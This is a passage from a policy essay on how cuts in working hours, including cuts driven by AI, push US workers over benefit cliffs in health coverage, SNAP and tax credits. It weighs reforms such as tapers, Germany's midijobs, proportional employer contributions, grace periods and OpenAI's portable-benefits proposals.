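| Weekly unemployment benefit if dismissed (not in totals) | $360 | $280 | $180 | $150 |

The totals leave out taxes and the small effect of pension saving on the premium tax credit. They also assume that a benchmark marketplace plan costs $8,000 a year and that Medicaid is worth the same. That price is probably a little low for a 40-year-old. The cheapest silver plan at that age averaged $651 a month in Texas and $710 in Nebraska in 2026 (Becker's, *States ranked by average lowest-cost ACA silver premiums in 2026*). Insurers proposed a median increase of 15% for 2027 (McGough, Ortaliza and colleagues, 2026, *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027*).

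The first cut, from 36 hours to 28, reduces pay by 22%. Total resources also fall by 22% if the worker claims the premium tax credit, which replaces most of the employer's health contribution. Someone who missed the 60-day enrolment window would have $29,994, or 36% less than before.

When hours fall from 28 to 18, pay falls by 36% but the total falls by only 23% or 24%, because public insurance becomes more generous and food assistance begins. In Nebraska, the final cut from 18 hours to 15 reduces pay by 17% and the total by 7%. In Texas, the same cut reduces pay by $3,120 and the total by $9,604, or 35%. At 15 hours, both workers have $18,060 in pay and food assistance, but only the Nebraskan has insurance. If the Texan bought the $8,000 plan, $10,060 would remain for everything else.

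Food assistance works much better at this point because the benefit changes gradually with income. The main federal programme, SNAP, pays a single person up to $306 a month from October 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture memorandum *SNAP* (2026). At 18 hours a week the worker earns $1,560 a month. The state ignores 20% of earnings and a standard $217, which leaves $1,031. It then subtracts any housing costs above half of that amount, and reduces the maximum benefit by 30% of what remains. The worker gets $112 a month at 18 hours and $205 at 15, so food assistance replaces about 36 cents of each dollar of lost pay.

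Even this taper ends in a small cliff. A single person's gross income cannot normally exceed $1,729 a month, and the worker reaches that limit at just under 20 hours a week, while still receiving about $51 a month in benefits. The benefit also depends on housing costs, so someone who lives rent-free would get only the $25 minimum at 18 hours.

People can look up such interactions for their own household and county with the Atlanta Fed's Policy Rules Database and its CLIFF calculators. Five states have adopted the calculators, and Florida requires its workforce agencies to use one when counselling clients. Counsellors mostly use them to show what a raise would do, but they could also show a Texan, before they agree to a 15-hour week, that working 18 more hours over the year would bring a tax credit of about $7,700, if the employer offered those hours.

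### Lowering the threshold

The simplest reform is to lower the hours or earnings required for coverage. If Congress reduced the employer mandate's threshold from 30 hours a week to 20, the worker on 28 hours would keep the employer's $8,132 contribution. The worker's total would rise by only $1,852, because the $6,280 tax credit would end. The change would mainly shift costs from taxpayers to the employer, who would pay an extra $5.59 for each hour the person worked.

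The cliff would then be at 20 hours. An employer who cut someone from 20 hours to 19 would save the same $9,172 a year in pay and premiums that it now saves by going from 30 to 29. The premium is also a larger share of pay in shorter jobs. It equals 26% of the $20-an-hour worker's pay at 30 hours, 39% at 20 and 78% at 10, so an employer facing a very low threshold might decide not to offer short jobs.

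Lower thresholds suit benefits whose cost rises with pay. An employer that must contribute 3% of wages to a pension owes little for a job of ten hours a week. For the same reason, Japan can lower its unemployment insurance minimum to ten hours a week with less risk than the United States could lower its health insurance threshold.

The same problem arises with the premium tax credit. If Congress lowered its minimum income from the poverty line to half that amount, the worker in Texas would keep the credit at 15 hours and lose it below 8. Fewer people have incomes that low, but those who fell below the new line would lose a credit of about $7,800 while earning less than $8,000.

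### What a taper costs

A taper spreads the loss over a range of income equal to the benefit's value divided by the taper rate. A $7,600 benefit withdrawn at 50 cents per extra dollar of income ends after $15,200 of extra income, and one withdrawn at 20 cents ends after $38,000. A government must therefore choose between a steep taper, which weakens the reward for work, and a gentle one, which pays benefits to people with higher incomes. It can avoid both problems only by making the benefit smaller.

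A single person loses the premium tax credit when their income passes $63,840. With a $15,000 benchmark plan, that loss is about $8,480. If Congress removed the limit and kept the buyer's share at 10.22% of income, the credit would shrink by about 10 cents for each extra dollar of income and end at roughly $146,800, so a small raise would no longer cost anyone thousands of dollars. But everyone with that plan and an income between $63,840 and $146,800 would receive a subsidy, and would keep about 10 cents less of each extra dollar than they do now.

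Removing a cliff thus raises the marginal rate for many people and lowers it for a few. Whether that increases total work depends on how many people the cliff had kept from working more. In a survey of Utah adults who had recently used safety-net programmes, cited by Bandoch and colleagues, 43% said they had deliberately limited their household's income to keep benefits, about twice the national figure of 22%, though the Utah question also covered decisions not to marry. Tax records suggest much smaller responses, at least among employees, so a government that replaced a cliff with a long taper should not count on a large increase in hours worked.

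Tapers also add up when they cover the same incomes. At 18 hours a week in Texas, an extra dollar of pay costs the worker about 36 cents in food assistance, 2 cents in tax credit and 8 cents in payroll tax, a total of 46 cents before any income tax. If another programme replaced its cliff with a taper of 30 cents per dollar over the same incomes, the worker would keep less than a quarter of each extra dollar.

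Bandoch and colleagues count more than 80 federal means-tested programmes, which cost the federal government nearly $1.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. They want Congress to align the programmes' taper rates and the incomes at which benefits end, and to create a "superwaiver" that would let states merge several programmes in trials. Alignment would prevent the worst overlaps, and one set of rules would be easier to understand. But if the combined benefits and the income range over which they are withdrawn stay the same, so does the average rate at which a household loses them.

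A steep taper protects a worker whose hours are falling. The usual objection to high marginal rates, that they discourage extra work, is weaker when the employer sets the hours and the worker cannot get more. Marinescu notes that research has generally found that generous support has limited effects on work, and that these effects would matter less if AI made jobs scarce for a long time.

### Germany's gradual contribution zone

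Germany phases in workers' contributions just above the monthly pay limit for minijobs, which corresponds to about ten hours of work a week at the minimum wage. Without this taper, a worker whose pay passed the limit would immediately owe about €130 a month in contributions, judging by figures from the Halle economic research institute IWH (2026).

Instead, employees who earn between €603.01 and €2,000 a month, in what Germans call a midijob, pay contributions on a reduced amount:

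reduced amount = (pay − 603) × 2,000 ÷ (2,000 − 603)

The pay used to calculate the employee's contributions is close to zero just above the limit and equals full pay at €2,000. At an employee rate of 21%, someone earning €1,000 a month pays about €119 in contributions instead of €210. The employer pays a higher share than usual, according to the health insurer TK's guide for employers.

The drawback for the worker is a higher marginal rate. Each extra euro of pay adds €1.43 to the reduced amount, and so about 30 cents to contributions, compared with 21 cents in an ordinary job. That rate applies over nearly €1,400 of monthly pay, whereas the cliff would have affected only people close to €603.

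Midijob workers have full health, long-term care and unemployment cover, and their lower contributions do not reduce their pensions, according to betanet's *Midijob* (2026), a guide to German social law. A person on the minimum wage of €13.90 an hour whose week fell from 28 hours to 18 and then 15 would remain a midijob worker. At 15 hours, they would earn about €904 a month and pay about €90 for all of that cover. Employers and other contributors make up the difference.

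However, Germany has tapered only the contributions, and the cover itself still begins and ends at the minijob limit. A worker whose pay falls from €620 a month to €600 saves about €5 in contributions but loses the health and unemployment cover that came with the job. The zone solves the problem for workers moving up from a minijob, but those moving down still lose their cover all at once, although at much shorter weekly hours than in the United States.

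### Employer contributions in proportion to hours

If employers paid for insurance by the hour, they would have no special reason to limit workers to 29 hours a week. Suppose the law kept the employer's full annual contribution of $8,132 for a 36-hour week and reduced it in proportion for shorter weeks. The employer would then contribute $4.34 for each hour worked. The table applies this formula to the average single premium of $9,804.

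| Hours a week | Employer pays now | Employer pays in proportion | Left for the worker | Share of the worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | $8,132 | $8,132 | $1,672 | 4% |
| 30 | $8,132 | $6,777 | $3,027 | 10% |
| 29 | $0 | $6,551 | $3,253 | 11% |
| 28 | $0 | $6,325 | $3,479 | 12% |
| 18 | $0 | $4,066 | $5,738 | 31% |
| 15 | $0 | $3,388 | $6,416 | 41% |

If employers paid health contributions in proportion to hours worked, cutting a worker from 30 hours a week to 29 would save the employer $226 a year instead of $8,132. An insurer that needs 324 hours of claims work a week would pay $73,188 a year whether it kept nine clerks on 36 hours or twelve on 27, so health costs would no longer affect its choice between dismissals and shorter weeks.

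This is less satisfactory for the worker, who has to pay more out of a smaller wage when the employer pays less. At 18 hours, the worker's share would be far more than the $400 that a subsidised marketplace plan costs in Texas.

Under the reform, the 10.22% affordability test would also give the worker a reason to cut from 30 hours to 29. At 30 hours, the worker's $3,027 premium would count as affordable, which would rule out the premium tax credit. At 29 hours, the $3,253 premium would not, and the worker could buy a marketplace plan for about $1,880. The worker would lose $1,040 in pay but save about $1,150 on insurance. If the employer owed nothing for people who bought their own plans, it would again prefer a 29-hour week. To remove the cliff, the law would have to require the employer to contribute whichever plan the worker chose.

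A smaller change would make the penalty proportional to hours worked. The IRS's main penalty for 2027, $3,780, works out to $2.42 an hour for someone working 30 hours a week. If employers owed that rate for anyone they did not insure, leaving out a 29-hour worker would cost them $3,654. They would still save about $4,500 after the penalty, so this would remove a little less than half of the incentive.

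Either way, employers who now pay nothing toward part-time workers' coverage would face higher costs. The $4.34 hourly contribution adds 22% to a $20 hourly wage. Some employers would recover the cost through slower wage growth, and some would create fewer part-time jobs, including for people who want part-time work and already have insurance through a spouse.

### Averaging and grace periods

Longer averaging periods protect people whose hours vary, but they can only postpone a permanent loss. If a programme requires a rolling average of 30 hours a week over 12 months, a worker who goes from 36 hours to 28 stays above the threshold for nine months. In general, the length of protection is:

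averaging period × (old hours − threshold) ÷ (old hours − new hours)

A cut from 36 hours to 18 leaves only four months of coverage, so the workers who lose the most pay have the least time to find other coverage. Doubling the averaging period doubles the time before coverage ends after a sudden cut. When hours decline steadily, the average lags behind current hours by half the averaging period, which is six months for a 12-month average.

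Averaging also delays the return of coverage. Suppose the worker drops from 36 hours a week to 18 for six months and then returns to full hours. The 12-month average falls below 30 after four months and returns to 30 eight months after full hours resume, so the six-month cut would leave the worker without coverage for ten months.

A grace period, which keeps coverage in place for a fixed time after someone falls below a threshold, avoids that result if the programme restores eligibility as soon as the hours return. Covering the six months would cost the employer $4,066. However, a fixed period ends on the same date whether a worker's hours are about to recover or never will. Employers who must pay for it also have a reason to dismiss people instead of cutting their hours, unless the grace period covers dismissed workers too.

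Some American states and counties are testing something similar for people who lose public benefits. According to the Atlanta Fed, people in Onondaga County, New York, who leave TANF (the federal and state cash assistance programme for poor families) get a payment equal to their old benefit for 12 months and half of it for another 12. On the same schedule, the $20 worker would get $8,132 toward insurance in the first year after losing the employer's plan and $4,066 in the second. This would split one large loss into two smaller ones, at a cost of $12,198 per worker.

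Our Chance TN, a pilot in Tennessee, replaces sudden losses of benefits with a gradual reduction as earnings rise. An Ohio pilot pays participants up to $8,000 as they reach milestones such as finishing a course. A pilot in Washington, D.C., for families who have been homeless adjusts their rent to offset cuts in other benefits. Florida has raised the income limit for its child care subsidy from 85% to 100% of the state's median income, with parents paying more as they earn more.

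These fixes are partial. Most pilots reach few people in particular programmes, and nearly all of them help people whose earnings are rising. A clerk who lost insurance because software reduced their weekly hours would not qualify for any of them. The evidence is also thin. The Atlanta Fed calls for more use of administrative data to measure whether participants advance, and most results so far come from the programmes themselves.

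### More than one way to qualify

A programme can also let people who fail one test qualify through another, as SNAP does. Most adults under 65 without a disability or a child under 14 can get SNAP food assistance for only three months in three years unless they work 80 hours a month. The $20-an-hour worker falls short of that at 18 hours a week, or 78 hours a month. But the law exempts anyone who earns at least 30 times the federal minimum wage each week, or $217.50, and this worker earns $300 even at 15 hours. Without that exemption, the $2,460 of food assistance in the 15-hour column would soon stop. Medicaid's new work requirement can also be met through a similar income test.

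Neither route helps people with both low pay and short hours. Someone who works 15 hours a week at the federal minimum wage earns $108.75 and fails both of SNAP's tests.

Eligibility for job-based insurance could instead depend partly on length of service. A rule might require employers to cover anyone who works at least 30 hours a week, or at least 20 hours after three years in the job. This would help people whose hours fall in a long-standing job because of partial automation, but it would not extend coverage to short casual jobs. The $20 worker would keep insurance at 28 hours but not at 18.

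Such a rule would favor workers who stay in their jobs over those who move, since a worker who left a shrinking job would have to start the three years again. It would also give employers a reason to end jobs just before the third anniversary. The risk is real, since employers in Canada and Spain timed the end of jobs to fit the qualifying dates for unemployment benefits, though replacing an experienced clerk costs more than replacing a seasonal worker.

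### Portable benefits and OpenAI's proposals

Portable benefits belong to the worker and follow them from job to job. *Principles for Worker Centered Benefits* (2025), from the Center for Labor and Just Economy at Harvard Law School, lists Social Security and state paid family leave programmes as existing examples, along with plans that some construction unions have long negotiated for members to use across employers. It describes new universal benefits as adding to employees' existing rights rather than replacing them. If they replaced those rights, an employer could offer a small account in place of a full health plan.

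If every employer paid $4.34 per hour worked into an account in the worker's name, someone with one job of 15 hours a week and another of 10 would collect about $5,600 a year toward insurance. Today, both employers could pay nothing. Because employers would contribute for every hour worked, none could avoid the cost by keeping a worker below a threshold.

But if the worker has no second job, the account gets only $3,388 a year, less than half the price of an $8,000 plan. Portability protects workers who change or combine jobs, but does little for a worker who has less work. A portable plan can also end coverage suddenly. The SAG-AFTRA Health Plan, for example, adds up a performer's earnings from every contributing producer, yet a performer who earns a dollar less than $28,933 in the year can lose all coverage.

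OpenAI endorsed portable benefits in an April 2026 policy paper on preparing for superintelligence. The company's summary of the paper, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, proposes to "decouple benefits from employers" so that health care, retirement and training follow workers across jobs. Another idea, the "efficiency dividend", would turn productivity gains from AI into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. The paper suggests encouraging employers and unions to test a 32-hour or four-day week with no loss of pay, and then to make the shorter week permanent or give workers "bankable paid time off", according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*.

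Whether a shorter week protected coverage would depend on how many hours still counted toward the 30-hour threshold. A worker who went from 40 hours to 32 would stay above it. But if the $20-an-hour worker on 36 hours also gave up one day in five, that worker would fall to 28.8 hours and could lose the health plan, even with pay kept at $720 a week. Giving the time off as paid leave would avoid this, because paid leave counts toward the mandate's hours. An employer that kept the 36-hour contract and gave the worker 7.2 hours of paid leave each week would still have a full-time employee under the law.

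OpenAI also proposes safety nets that would automatically expand cash assistance, training and wage insurance when disruption from AI passes defined limits. Research Live reports that the triggers would include unemployment rates, which don't capture cuts in workers' hours, and signs of displacement in particular regions or industries. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that help for particular industries could repeat the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

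OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in public programmes that cushion workers, because they could make rapid adoption of AI more acceptable. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes the economist Lucia Velasco, who calls OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out" but thinks the proposals deserve serious attention. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described the paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism", because changes on this scale need years of political work. Goldman also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest donor to a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

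Labour organisations proposed portable benefits long before OpenAI did, and commercial interest does not make them a bad idea. The more practical weakness is that the summary gives no contribution rate, cost or source of funds. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants to develop them, partly in credits for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's June policy agenda (2026) supports training and wider access to AI more firmly than portable benefits, which it lists among the things that a more ambitious programme "contemplates".

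### Coverage that does not depend on work

Covering people whether or not they work is the surest way to keep a cut in hours from ending their insurance. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* argues that separating health insurance from private employers would ease the disruption from AI-related job losses. The case is at least as strong for partial automation, where workers can lose coverage while keeping their jobs.

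The difficulty is paying for this coverage. If every insured adult cost $8,000 a year, and the government funded this with a flat tax on wages averaging $60,000 per insured adult, the rate would be 13.3%. The worker earning $20 an hour would pay $4,992 a year at 36 hours a week and $2,080 at 15 hours, with the same coverage in both cases. Someone earning $120,000 a year would pay $16,000. Most of the tax would replace premiums that employers and workers already pay, but it would shift the burden toward higher earners and add 13.3 points to the marginal tax rate on wages. Nearly 157 million people would also have to give up or change their employer plans.

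In a much narrower reform, Congress could end the coverage gap by letting people below the poverty line claim the premium tax credit. The IRS contribution table for 2027 has no lower limit, so lawmakers would not need a new formula. At 15 hours a week in Texas, the worker would pay $335 for the benchmark plan and receive a credit of $7,665. The final three-hour cut would then reduce the worker's total resources by 7%, as in Nebraska, instead of 35%.

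One objection is that this would reward states for refusing to expand Medicaid. States that expanded pay a tenth of the cost of covering the people who gained eligibility, while the federal government pays the whole tax credit. Some might drop the expansion and rely on the credit instead. Congress could prevent that by restricting the change to states that have never expanded, but voters in a state like Nebraska, which helps pay for its expansion, might reasonably object that Texas would get similar coverage without paying for it.

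Supporters of work requirements would also object on principle, but their argument hardly applies to a clerk who wants 36 hours of work when the employer can offer only 15.

### Matching the design to the loss

A grace period is the best fit for a temporary cut in hours, such as six months at half time while an insurer rebuilds its customer base. It costs little, and the worker returns to the same plan. Work sharing also protects coverage during a temporary cut if the employer joins a scheme.

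Workers with irregular hours need an eligibility test that averages their hours over time. A person who alternates between 40 hours one week and 20 the next averages 30, and a 12-month test would treat them the same as someone who works 30 hours every week. Freelancers may need to be assessed over several years. Germany's artists' fund lets members fall below its earnings minimum in two years out of six. Under the same rule, a voice actor who missed the American performers' minimum by $853 in a single year would keep coverage.

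If AI removes a few hours a year and they do not come back, grace periods eventually run out and average hours fall below the threshold. Only a benefit with no cutoff will prevent the eventual loss of coverage. A pension would need contributions on every dollar of pay, as Australia now requires for most workers. For health insurance, proportional employer contributions would stop employers from favouring 29-hour weeks, but public subsidies would have to cover the part of the premium that people working short weeks could not afford. The United States already has most of such a system for people above the poverty line. The largest remaining gap for the $20 worker is below that line, in the states that did not expand Medicaid.

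Neither the employer nor the worker may know at first whether a cut in hours is temporary or permanent. A rule could therefore start with a grace period and then make the employer's contribution proportional to hours. For example, an employer that cut a worker from 36 hours to 18 could be required to pay its full contribution for six months and half after that. A short slump would then leave coverage unchanged, and a permanent cut would cost the worker $4,066 a year in employer contributions instead of $8,132.
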